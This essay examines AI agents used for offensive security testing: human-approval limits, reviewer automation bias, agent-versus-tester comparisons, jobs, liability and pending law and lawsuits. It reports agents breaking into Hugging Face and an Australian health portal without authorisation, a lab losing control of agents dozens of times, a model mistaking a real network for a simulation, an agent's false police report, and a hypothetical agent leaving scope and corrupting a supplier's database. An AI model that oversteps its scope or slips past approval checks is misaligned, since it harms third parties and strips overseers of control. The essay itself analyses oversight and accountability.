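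Human approval does not stop malicious operators, because they can approve the attack themselves, as in the 2025 espionage campaign, or turn the approval setting off, as in the Thai case. Happe and colleagues therefore call it a safety measure rather than a security measure.

They still want people to oversee agents outside contained test environments, and suggest that governments use existing cybersecurity laws to require this of regulated companies. That seems reasonable as protection against accidents, as long as nobody relies on it to prevent crime.

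### Why nobody can approve everything

If an agent takes 5,000 actions during a test and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each, the review takes about 14 hours without a break. Ten seconds is also very little time to work out what a command will do on an unfamiliar machine. At two minutes per action, the review would take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks.

Real operations can involve thousands of actions. A person who spent only ten seconds approving each of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face intrusion would have needed about 49 hours.

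The operator therefore has to require approval only for certain kinds of action. If 100 of the 5,000 actions need approval and each gets three minutes, the review takes five hours. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, advice from Amazon's cloud business, warns that sending every action to a person produces "rubber-stamp approvals". It recommends pausing the agent only for high-risk operations and giving the reviewer enough context to decide.

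With selective approval, a reviewer can't stop an action that the rules never send for review. Suppose one of the 5,000 actions would damage a database. A tired person reviewing all of them has a 50 percent chance of noticing it, while a fresh person reviewing 100 has a 95 percent chance of noticing it if it is among them. Selective review is more likely to stop the action if the rules have more than about a 53 percent chance (0.5 divided by 0.95) of sending it for review. If that chance is 90 percent, selective review stops the action 85.5 percent of the time. About one such action in seven would still get through, so the operator should block the most damaging actions outright.

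### Which actions need a person

Published guidance largely agrees on the kinds of action that need approval. *Security Autonomy Matrix* bases an agent's freedom on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone can undo it. OWASP requires a human decision before any irreversible action. It also requires the agent to consult a person when it finds something unexpected, exceeds a set level of impact, is unsure whether a target is in scope or encounters a legal problem. The Cloud Security Alliance's checklist calls for approval of ambiguous actions as well as high-risk ones.

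According to CyberScoop, the guidance from the six agencies calls for a person to approve high-impact actions, and for the system's designers, rather than the agent, to decide which actions those are. This safeguard is important because an agent can misjudge its situation. Mythos 5 convinced itself that a real network was simulated, and an agent that made the same mistake could classify a harmful action as harmless and take it without asking for approval.

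OWASP divides actions into those that are automatic, those that need approval and those that are prohibited. An operator might apply this division to an ordinary company network as follows.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Look for machines on the approved list | Automatic, with a speed limit | It rarely does lasting harm |
| Try a login found during the test on another approved machine | Automatic, with a limit on attempts | Repeated failures could lock out staff |
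| Open a database that may hold personal records | Needs approval | Nobody can undo the exposure |
| Change a setting on a system in daily use | Needs approval | It could interrupt the business |
| Enter a supplier's machine | Prohibited without the supplier's permission | The network owner cannot consent for the supplier |
| Delete the owner's data | Prohibited | The tester can prove the weakness without it |

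The third row may be the hardest to apply, because the agent may not know what a database contains before opening it. The owner can help by marking the sensitive databases beforehand and putting a fake record in each one for the agent to find.

Many testing firms already seem cautious about using AI for riskier work. CREST found that providers use it mainly for reporting, reconnaissance and analysis, and rely heavily on people for higher-risk stages.

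Official advice is more cautious still. In a summary reprinted by New Business, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most autonomous attacks on live networks. The advice suits a company buying its first agent, but it does not explain how an experienced red team can run a risky test well. DIGIT reports that the centre has since issued interim advice on autonomy, monitoring and human oversight, and is working on formal guidance to replace it.

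### When reviewers agree with the machine

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may defer to the agent because of automation bias, which makes people accept a machine's recommendation when they would have decided differently by themselves. Happe and colleagues warn that this bias could lead people to approve destructive actions. They cite a 2025 study by Liel and Zalmanson on how people conform to an AI system's judgement when they work with it.

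That study is about collaboration between people and AI in general, so it does not show how often penetration testers approve a harmful action. But a reviewer could easily come to defer to the agent during a test. The agent may have more information than the reviewer about the network it has just explored, most of its requests will be harmless, and each refusal delays the work. A reviewer who has lost skill through relying on agents would be even less able to judge the requests.

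The operator can reduce mistaken approvals by showing the reviewer the target, the proposed change and the evidence before the agent's recommendation. The operator can also measure them by adding fake requests that break the rules and blocking these from running even if the reviewer approves them. A reviewer who approves 5 out of 20 fake requests is missing about a quarter of the harmful actions. The operator should then prohibit more kinds of action, or give the reviewer fewer requests and more time for each.

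## Dividing the work between agents and human professionals

Security companies often promise that AI will augment human professionals, not replace them. Whether they keep that promise depends on what they mean by "augment", because a person who approves an agent's actions does much less of the work than a penetration tester who plans and carries out a whole test.

### What the promise means

The forecast that people will still have a role alongside automated hacking tools is older than today's language models. In 2016, Carnegie Mellon professor David Brumley was preparing for a contest between automated hacking systems. He expected that people would always supply the expertise and creativity, while automation supplied speed and scale, according to the university's *CMU Professor To Compete in Computer Vs. Computer Hacking*.

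For some companies, the promise that AI won't replace human testers describes a design goal. Xint's *AI won't replace human pentesters and security teams* explains that the company automates the long hours of reading code so that people can decide what matters and make repairs. Testers can still lose their jobs when a product meets this goal, because a firm whose staff each do three times as much may need fewer of them.

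The promise can also be a safety condition. In TechNadu's *AI Runs Fast But Humans Steer*, Brumley, who now also works for the security company Bugcrowd, warns that agents hallucinate and take harmful actions. A competent person therefore has to supervise them, but that requirement protects only the supervisor's job.

A promise to keep human professionals involved is sometimes mainly reassurance. After a study in which an agent beat most of the professionals it competed with, HackerOne wrote that offensive security "is not becoming automated or humanless". VerSprite's *AI Agents vs Humans in Penetration Testing* concludes from the same study that AI should "augment—not replace—human expertise". Both companies sell the work of human testers. They may be right, but customers can't check such a promise unless the company also explains what would count as breaking it.

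OpenAI uses "augment" differently. Clint Gibler told CyberWire (2026) that the company wants to "augment defenders" while giving attackers as little as possible. This policy concerns who gets the technology, so a product that replaced every tester could satisfy it.

The Carnegie Mellon team behind Incalmo has mostly promised cheaper security tests. Brian Singer, who led the work, says in HSToday's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks* that only big companies can afford human red teams, and that even they might use them only once or twice a year. AI could run such tests constantly. Lujo Bauer and Vyas Sekar, two professors on the team, wrote for Carnegie Mellon University that they wanted to "empower defenders with AI-assisted tools".

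Singer was less reassuring about jobs in *Autonomous cyberattacks*, an episode of the mnemonic security podcast. He hoped to automate at least "some of" a red team's work and predicted that security would become "fully autonomous on both sides" within three to five years. He also said that he was interested in tools that assist people and that he had just founded a company in the field.

The Incalmo paper's ethics statement does not list professional testers among the affected groups, although Singer and colleagues present spending less on experts as a main benefit. Testers belong on that list because the tool might replace their work, even if the benefits to others outweigh the harm to them.

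A company that promises to protect jobs should publish how many testers it employs, with a separate count for beginners. If it treats human involvement as a design goal, it should report how often a person's decision changed a test. If it treats human involvement as a safety condition, it should measure how many of the agent's mistakes its reviewers catch.

### How agents, people and mixed teams compare

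Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024) built 33 vulnerable systems for *AutoPenBench* and compared an agent working alone with one that a person could assist. The agent broke into 7 systems alone (21 percent) and 21 with help (64 percent). Help raised its successes from 6 to 13 on the 22 textbook exercises and from 1 to 8 on the 11 systems with real published flaws.

Human help greatly improved the performance of a weak agent in these tests, which used models from 2024. Nobody measured how many systems the helpers could have broken into without the agent, so the results don't show whether it made them more effective.

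The ARTEMIS study, *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), tested ten professionals working by themselves and several agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers compared the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's work with the professionals' results. They scored each weakness by how hard it was to find and exploit, and added 1 to 8 points for its severity.

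| Tester | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| Codex, a general coding agent, with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 25.4 |

The scoring favoured difficult attacks more than an ordinary test would, but this does not explain the agent's high ranking. The better version of ARTEMIS still ranks second on severity alone and third on the number of valid findings.

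ARTEMIS made mistakes that a professional would probably have noticed. Two of the 11 reports from its better version were wrong, as were five of the 11 from the other version. In one case it mistook failed logins for successful ones. Because it had trouble with graphical interfaces, it also missed a serious weakness that eight of the ten professionals found. But it broke into an old server that the professionals gave up on when their browsers would not load its page.

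The study has limits that affect the results of both the agents and the professionals. The university's IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked. Most penetration tests last one to two weeks, which gives people more time to follow up on what they find than they had in the study. The agents used models from 2025, so the same harness might do considerably better with current ones.

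The largest comparison of mixed teams with human-only teams is NeuroGrid, a capture-the-flag contest that the training company Hack The Box held in November 2025. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight had 72 hours to solve 36 puzzles. About 73 percent of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46 percent of the human-only teams.

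According to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team*, the AI teams solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of human-only teams overall, but at only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5 percent. Teams were not randomly assigned to groups, so the overall figure may partly reflect who entered. More than half of the human-only teams solved nothing, and some may hardly have tried. The top 5 percent of the AI group included only six teams.

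Hack The Box (2026) emphasises speed and reports that AI let elite teams produce up to 4.1 times as much. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, adds that less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. If that holds for paid work, agents will be most helpful to people who already know how to test a network.

None of these three studies compared people, agents and mixed teams on the same tasks. They support pairing people with the agents of 2024 and 2025, but can't show how much a person still adds to the strongest agents of late 2026.

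### Which is cheaper?

Lin and colleagues advertise a cost of $18 an hour for ARTEMIS, compared with $60 for a professional, based on average US pay of $125,034 a year. The $18 version beat half of the professionals, but the version that came second cost $59 an hour, almost as much as a professional.

Neither figure includes the researcher who watched the agent throughout. Adding one supervisor at $60 an hour would bring the totals to $78 and $119 an hour, although one supervisor might be able to watch several agents. But a comparison with staff wages understates the cost of human testing, because customers pay a testing firm more than its staff earn.

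A similar dispute concerns "The Last Ones", AISI's simulated company network. Bowley (2026), in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, argued that a human expert would be cheaper than Claude Mythos Preview, which completed 3 of 10 attempts. Bowley assumed the expert would need 14 hours, but AISI usually estimates 20. Pensar, a security company, put the model's cost much higher.

| Estimate | Cost per attempt | Success rate | Cost per success |
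|---|---|---|---|
| Bowley: expert, 14 hours | $1,750–2,625 | Assumed 100% | $1,750–2,625 |
| Expert at the same rates, 20 hours | $2,500–3,800 | Assumed 100% | $2,500–3,800 |
| Bowley: Mythos Preview | $880 | 30% | $2,900–3,500 |
| Pensar: Mythos Preview | $3,500–5,000 | 30% | $12,000–17,000 |
| Mythos Preview, from AISI's later prices | $425 | 30% | About $1,400 |

Pensar multiplied the full budget of 100 million tokens by Anthropic's list prices. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* (Crosley, 2026) reports that AISI priced runs of that length in July at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview cost five times as much per token, which gives the $425 in the last row if it used tokens in a similar way. Bowley started from a similar price for Opus but roughly doubled the result, assuming Mythos would need more tokens for the harder steps. AISI's limit of 100 million tokens leaves little room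 for those extra tokens.

The agent is cheaper in the last row, but that result depends on a success rate from only ten attempts. If the true rate was between 7 and 65 percent, each success cost between about $6,000 and $650. Agents have a clearer advantage in later results. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, completed AISI's much harder Zero Energy range every time, at a median cost of $168.

Model use is a small part of the price of a real test. A mock attack has traditionally cost about $30,000 for two weeks' work (Fortune, 2026). Suppose such a test takes 80 hours of a tester's time at $150 an hour, or $12,000. If an agent does most of the work for $1,000 and leaves 20 hours for the tester, the cost falls to $4,000. Halving the model's price would save another $500, while halving the tester's remaining hours would save $1,500. The firm's easiest way to cut costs further is therefore to reduce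 the human checking.

### Why augmentation may not last

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that when machines take over most of a skilled job, people still have to deal with whatever the machine can't handle, but they get less practice at the work. Happe and colleagues quote her concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills", meaning the skills of supervisors who, unlike those who would replace them, had once done the job by hand.

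Happe and colleagues think the same could happen in security. Beginners learn by running basic scans, sorting alerts and reading logs, and agents can now do much of this. If firms stop paying beginners to do it, the next generation may be able to start an agent but not to correct it. Happe and colleagues also cite studies in medicine in which relying on AI diagnosis made practitioners worse at working independently.

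If agents led firms to hire fewer beginners, the firms would save money for years before they noticed a shortage of senior testers. Suppose an industry has 1,000 senior testers, and 80 of them leave each year. It hires 200 beginners a year, of whom 80 become senior testers after five years, so the number of seniors stays constant. If firms begin hiring only 50 beginners a year, of whom 20 will become seniors, the number of seniors will not change for five years, because earlier recruits will still be finishing their training. Five years after that, if seniors keep leaving at 8 percent a year, only about 744 will remain.

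A single firm has little reason to prevent a shortage of experts by training beginners, because competitors can hire the people it paid to train. Each firm can therefore sensibly cut training, even if all of them later regret the shortage.

People may also hand over more work than they intended. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) observed teams at an in-person hacking contest and found that many had planned to cooperate with an AI assistant but gave it entire tasks once they were under pressure. A contest is an artificial setting, but testing firms also work to deadlines, so their staff may do the same.

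AI might also open a new route into the profession. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a person with no testing experience who used an AI assistant on hacking puzzles, and reports that the assistant made it easier to get started. This is weak evidence that a beginner could later supervise an agent on a live network, but it suggests that agents could help firms train new testers.

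How much the loss of human skill matters depends on how often agents fail in ways that only an expert would notice. Few people worry that calculators have made accountants worse at long division, and the loss of security skills would matter much less if agents became as reliable as calculators. Agents are not yet that reliable, and defenders can deliberately mislead them. Expertise also takes years to rebuild, so training too few people is probably a worse mistake than training too many.

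### The case for replacement

Supporters of automation point to a shortage of staff. Happe and colleagues cite an estimate by ISC2, a professional association, that the world needs 4.7 million more cybersecurity workers. That figure covers all of cybersecurity, and penetration testing is a small part of it. It also measures need, and many organisations that need a specialist can't afford one. A shortage of experts also does little to help beginners if nobody will train them.

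A better argument for using agents is that some organisations never get tested. An agent that tests a small charity's network doesn't take work from a human tester if the charity would never have hired one.

Replacing some human testers with agents could be justified even where people lose work, because penetration tests are meant to protect the people who depend on the network. Suppose human testers can examine 1,000 vulnerable networks a year and find a serious attack path in 80 percent of them, while agents can examine 10,000 and find one in 40 percent. Human testers would warn 800 owners, and agents would warn 4,000. It would be hard to justify leaving the additional 3,200 owners, and everyone whose data they hold, at risk to preserve testers' jobs.

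In this example, however, the industry can use both people and agents. If people keep testing the 1,000 networks whose owners already pay for it, and agents test the other 9,000, together they warn 4,400 owners. Most of the benefit comes from reaching untested networks, and very little comes from dismissing testers. If testers do lose their jobs, the principle of justice supports helping them retrain, because the loss falls on them while many people share the benefit.

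### Hiring and pay in 2026

Public figures on the hiring and pay of penetration testers are scarce, so nobody can yet say with confidence whether agents are displacing these workers. Lin and colleagues cite average pay of $125,034, a 2025 figure from the job site Indeed. It is a useful baseline for later comparisons but can't show a trend on its own.

The closest evidence of what customers want is a survey by Cobalt, which sells penetration tests. ReversingLabs reports that reliance on AI automation for testing fell from 29 percent in 2025 to 9 percent in 2026. Of the organisations surveyed, 78 percent said that fully automated AI scanners miss critical flaws, and 47 percent favoured combining AI with human expertise. Cobalt benefits from this conclusion, and customers' disappointment with scanners may not extend to the best attack-planning agents.

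Start-ups expect the opposite. Fortune describes a company called A that raised $37 million to use AI to break into its customers' systems continuously. SecurityWeek reports that another, Armadin, aims to do what traditional red teams can't now that attackers use AI. These companies are evidence of what some investors expect, but we can't tell from them how many customers will dismiss their testers.

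Agents could also increase demand for people in related jobs. According to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws using models from Anthropic and OpenAI, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month. Somebody has to check and repair these flaws. A tester who loses work to an agent might find a job repairing them, although that requires different skills.

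Anyone who collects better employment figures should count beginners and experts separately, because the total could hold steady for years while the jobs that train new testers disappear.

### Who should plan the attack?

Traditionally, a person has chosen the strategy and software has carried out the steps, as Brumley described in 2016. This division leaves the most skilled work to people. It is also slow and expensive, because every test needs someone who can plan it.

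Attack-planning agents such as Incalmo automate the creative strategy that many people had expected to remain human work. When Singer and colleagues replaced all the conventional programs that carry out Incalmo's steps with agents running Claude Sonnet 3.5, the system failed on all three networks tested. With that model, planning was easier to automate than reliable execution, but the strongest models can now do both.

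The usual proposal is for the agent to plan the attack and a person to check its findings. Jay Kaplan, who runs the testing company Synack, calls this "AI‑first and human‑validated" in *Agentic AI Pen Testing* (Kaplan, 2026). This arrangement is cheap enough to use on many more networks, but the reviewer sees only what the agent reports. Someone checking ARTEMIS's 11 reports could have rejected the two false ones, but would have had no reason to look for the serious weakness that eight professionals found and ARTEMIS did not report.

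A person and an agent can also test the same network separately and compare results. The ARTEMIS study suggests that the two would find considerably more weaknesses this way than either would alone. Its ten professionals found 49 different weaknesses in total, but none found more than 13, and most weaknesses appeared in only one or two reports.

Separate tests also give a rough estimate of how many weaknesses both testers missed. Suppose the person finds 12 weaknesses and the agent finds 10, including 6 of the person's 12. The agent found half of the person's weaknesses, so if it also found half of all the weaknesses, there are about 20 in total. The two testers found 16 of them, so about 4 remain. The true number is probably higher, because people and agents both tend to find the easy ones.

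Testing everything twice, once with an agent and once with people, would give up much of the saving from automation. A firm could instead have people plan one test in four without seeing the agent's results, with a beginner working beside an expert each time. The firm would learn what its agent tends to miss, its experts would stay in practice, and beginners would get some of the experience that automation is taking away. For an organisation that has never had a test, one planned by an agent and checked by a competent reviewer is still much better than no test.

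## Deciding who answers for harm

An agent will sometimes damage something during a test, however the firm divides the work between agents and people, and the victim will want to know who will put it right. With older tools, that responsibility usually fell to the person who ran the tool. An attack-planning agent combines one party's harness with another party's model, so each party can blame someone else.

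### A newer model in an old tool

Suppose a testing firm has a manufacturer's written permission to attack its network. The firm uses a free harness from 2025 that prompts the model to check, before each step, whether the target is in scope. The agent stayed in scope in all 20 practice runs with last year's model. The firm then switches to a model released the week before and changes nothing else. The agent finds a login for a server belonging to the manufacturer's payroll supplier, classifies the server as in scope, and corrupts a database on it. The supplier, which did not know about the test, spends $300,000 on repairs.

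Happe and colleagues use a similar case, in which a stronger model gets past safeguards that were adequate when the tool-maker wrote them. They judge it by the two conditions philosophers usually set for blame, control and knowledge. A person had control if they acted freely and could have prevented the harm, and had knowledge if they understood, or could reasonably have foreseen, what might happen.

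The testing firm meets both conditions. It chose the new model and could have repeated the practice runs before using it. The firm could not have known that the agent would misjudge this particular server, but blame doesn't require foreseeing the exact mistake. It is enough that the firm should have expected a new model to make some different decisions.

The tool-maker had less control because it could not see who was using the harness or recall the copies. But it knew that users could change the model, because it had built the harness to allow this. Its scope check also relied on the model it was meant to restrain. An address filter would have kept the agent off the supplier's server whichever model the firm used.

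The model-maker knew more about the model than anyone else involved, but it knew the least about the test. If its own trials had shown that the model sometimes acted outside the scope it was given, it should have warned customers. If it never ran such trials, its ignorance is a poor excuse. However, it could not have known about the payroll login, and it could not have intervened if the firm had downloaded the weights.

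Only the manufacturer knew beforehand that its network was connected to the supplier's. It could have listed the supplier as off limits or suspended the login during the test, so it shares the blame if it forgot to do either.

Happe and colleagues also consider a provider that upgrades a hosted model while the tool stays the same. This moves much of the control to the provider, because a firm can't repeat its practice runs after a change it doesn't know about. The provider should announce the upgrade and let customers keep the old version long enough to test the new one.

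### Delegation and distributed responsibility

Happe and colleagues borrow a rule from the law on people who act through others: whoever delegates a task remains responsible for the foreseeable results. The testing firm therefore can't shift all responsibility to the companies that made the model and the harness. This conclusion assumes that those companies were honest, and it would change if the model had a backdoor or the harness contained hidden malicious instructions.

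It makes sense to start by holding the firm responsible, because it decided to run the agent. But this gives little guidance on what the other parties owe, or on harm the firm could not have foreseen.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's theory of distributed moral responsibility covers both. It is meant for cases where many people's actions are harmless individually but seriously harmful in combination. By default, it holds everyone who causally contributed fully responsible, whatever they intended. Each of the four parties in the payroll case would therefore bear full responsibility, rather than a quarter of it, unless there was a good reason to make an exception.

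The theory prevents anyone from escaping responsibility by pointing to the next party. The objection is that it seems to blame people for things nobody could have foreseen. Happe and colleagues stipulate in their version of the case that the tool-maker could not reasonably have anticipated either the new model's ability or its way around the safeguards. Blaming the tool-maker would then mean "backdating accountability" to a time when it had neither the knowledge nor the power to prevent the harm.

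One reply is that causing harm, owing repair and deserving blame are separate. If a driver's brakes fail without warning and the car hits a parked one, the driver has caused the damage and may have to pay for it, but need not be blamed. Happe and colleagues accept part of this reply. They say that the tool-maker's lack of foresight weakens the case for blaming it, but that the tool-maker still played a part in causing the harm.

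| Party | Did it contribute? | Should it help with repairs? | Does it deserve blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing firm | Yes | Yes, before anyone else | Yes, because it skipped the practice runs |
| Tool-maker | Yes | At least by correcting the harness | Some, if it could have foreseen that its check might fail |
| Model-maker | Yes | Yes, if the model had a fault it should have found | Depends on what its trials showed or would have shown |
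| Manufacturer | Yes | Yes, if it left the supplier off the list | Some, if it knew about the login |

Floridi's default works well for deciding who has to explain themselves and help repair the damage, but it is too harsh as a rule about blame.

The tool-maker's excuse has also weakened. In 2023 few people could have predicted how well later models would attack networks, but by late 2026 every tool-maker can foresee that a stronger model might get around its checks.

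### Why not hold the agent responsible?

Most writers treat an agent as a tool of the people who built and started it, without the freedom or understanding that blame requires. This is less obvious for an agent than for a scanner, because an agent can select its own targets, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face identified the attack as unethical in their reasoning.

There is also a practical reason to hold companies responsible rather than agents, and it doesn't depend on what agents understand. An agent has no money to compensate a victim, and blaming it would make it easier for companies to avoid responsibility for their own decisions.

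*Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains that courts generally can't judge whether an act was legal unless the actor has some legal status, and AI systems have none. The institute proposes giving agents legal duties without legal rights. A court could then find that an agent had broken the law, but a person or company would still have to pay.

Since January 2026, California has not allowed a company that developed, modified or used an AI system to defend itself in a civil case by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

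### What unauthorised-access laws require

Legislators wrote most hacking laws with deliberate intruders in mind. The basic offence in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires the accused to have known the access was unauthorised. A person can also commit an offence by recklessly impairing a computer, but only if they knew their act was unauthorised.

Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, someone who intentionally breaks into a computer can be guilty of causing damage they never intended, though this offence generally doesn't cover people who get in by accident.

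A tester who honestly expected the agent to stay in scope would therefore probably not be guilty in either country, but one who watched it approach the payroll server and let it continue would be at greater legal risk. Nobody can be sure, because these laws predate software that chooses its own targets.

Hanstock suggests self-driving cars as a model for reform. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car is immune from certain driving offences while the self-driving feature is on, and liability passes to the authorised company behind the vehicle. This model would suit a security service in which one company supplies the whole agent. It fits the payroll case badly because the testing firm assembled the agent from other people's parts, so immunity would protect the party that made the riskiest choice. The UK government promised in December 2025 to add a defence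 for cybersecurity research to the Computer Misuse Act.

### Who pays, and what contracts can shift

The payroll supplier probably cares more about its $300,000 than about a conviction. It could bring a tort claim, which, Lawfare explains, lets people sue for compensation when negligent or dangerous activities harm them. In a negligence case, the supplier would have to show that somebody failed to take reasonable care, which is hard for an outsider because the firm and the model-maker hold most of the evidence.

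In the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, Ramakrishnan proposes that if a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, the case should go to a jury even if the victim has no further evidence of carelessness. Entering a stranger's server would seem to qualify.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had attacked real organisations, but a company worried about lawsuits might prefer not to search. A legal duty to look for such incidents and report them would reduce this problem.

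A contract can decide whether the testing firm or its customer ultimately pays for civil claims. If the customer has promised to cover claims by outsiders, such as a supplier, the firm can pay the supplier and then recover the money from the customer. The contract does not limit the supplier's right to sue, though, and no contract can transfer criminal guilt.

Large AI developers may be able to use contract terms to shift their liability onto smaller customers. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, has drafted a model state law that would void such terms. The law would treat the developer as the AI model's manufacturer unless someone else had altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Connecting a model to a harness would probably not count as such an alteration, because people normally use models that way.

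The draft would also allow joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any responsible party. Suppose a court assigns 60 percent of the payroll damage to the testing firm, 20 percent to the manufacturer, 15 percent to the model-maker and 5 percent to the tool-maker, and the firm is bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the supplier recovers $120,000. Under joint and several liability, it could collect all $300,000 from the model-maker, which would then have to pursue the others.

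This comes close to Floridi's full responsibility, but applied to compensation rather than moral judgement. It is harsh on a model-maker that was 15 percent at fault, but the alternative leaves the loss with a supplier that did nothing wrong. It would be much harder to justify against two academics who had published the harness for free, since one such claim could ruin them.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It has two exemptions that matter to researchers who build attack-planning agents. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions.

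A university team that runs its prototype on a simulated network is probably exempt from the EU AI Act under Article 2(8), but the exemption doesn't cover tests on a company's live network. It is unclear whether the team would stay exempt if it published the code. If an open-source release counts as putting the agent into service, the Act would apply to a high-risk agent.

Neither exemption protects researchers from hacking laws or claims for damages. If the team's agent corrupted a payroll database, the supplier could still sue.

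The Act places separate duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c) requires them to report serious incidents, but its scope is unclear. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages. The company has not said whether it reported a June break-in at an Australian government health portal.

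The Act defines a serious incident mainly by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent that steals a few passwords may cause none of these, although the theft is a useful warning. LawAI favours interpreting the reporting duty according to its purpose, which is to keep regulators informed. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes research models that have not yet reached the market. The duty may therefore not cover some of the most dangerous tests, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, which mostly involved a research model.

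### The draft SAFE AI Act

On 19 November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the US Congress published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. The act would include civil penalties, mandatory incident reports and emergency powers to stop a dangerous model, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). States could still adopt stronger rules.

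A fuller discussion draft followed in early December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), it would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. What it covers depends largely on whose intention counts. OpenAI did not intend its agents to attack Hugging Face, so that attack seems clearly unintended. In the payroll case, the tester wanted the agent to attack one company and it damaged another, which probably counts as unintended too. When a criminal directs an agent to attack a victim and it does so, the action is not unintended in the same way, and the victim might get nothing from the developer.

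The best argument for such a rule is that developers know their models better than anyone else, decide when to release them and can usually afford to pay for accidents. Outsiders now bear most of that cost. But a developer doesn't choose the network or supervise the test. If it had to pay for harm caused by every careless operator, it would probably refuse more work from careful ones. Dividing the final cost according to fault, as the Future of Life Institute proposes, would reduce this problem.

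The draft is not law, and it has only one Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues consider delay its biggest weakness, because most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would not apply until July 2028.

### Lawsuits over the July incidents

Nobody is publicly known to face criminal charges over the July 2026 incidents. The FBI declined to comment on OpenAI's case that month (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). In August, fifteen Republican state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). The lack of charges does little to show whether the companies were careless, because hacking offences usually require intent or knowledge.

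Three civil suits followed, all in San Francisco Superior Court. Their claims are still allegations.

| Date in 2026 | Who is suing | Defendants | Main legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | OpenAI | California's computer crime law |
| 12 November | Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX | Unfair competition |
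| 16 November | California's attorney general | OpenAI | Public nuisance and unfair competition |

California's computer crime law applies to someone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). LASST therefore has to address whether OpenAI acted knowingly. It uses California's ban on the autonomy defence to argue that OpenAI is responsible for what its agents did. It also accuses the company of knowing that its agents were running amok without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*.

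Even if LASST proves that OpenAI knew the agents were misbehaving, that wouldn't show it knew they were inside Hugging Face, which OpenAI didn't learn until days after the attack. The ban on the autonomy defence removes an excuse, but it doesn't prove what OpenAI knew. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

The attorney general's case depends less on what OpenAI knew about Hugging Face in particular. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions and obstructing the investigation. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Only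 the cases OpenAI knew about before July support the claim that the attack was foreseeable.

*California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory faces. That may be a fair complaint about enforcement, but it is a weak argument that OpenAI could not have foreseen the harm, since a danger common to the whole industry is easier to foresee. California is seeking $2,500 per violation. If each of about 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be roughly $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court order to change its testing could matter far more.

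The nonprofits' broader suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), covers both the Hugging Face attack and later revelations, such as an AI agent's false report to the Philadelphia police. Including these helps to show a pattern across the industry, but a court would still have to decide what each company did wrong.

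### When the victim is in another country

Accountability across borders can depend on who was harmed, as the break-in at the Australian health portal shows. OpenAI's agents entered a Medicare data portal in June but did not reach individuals' medical records. The Australian government learned of it almost three months later. The company apologised and admitted that it should have notified the government promptly (Smalley and Greig, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*). It thus accepted some responsibility without a court finding it at fault. A national government can get this kind of attention from an American company more easily than a small foreign business can.

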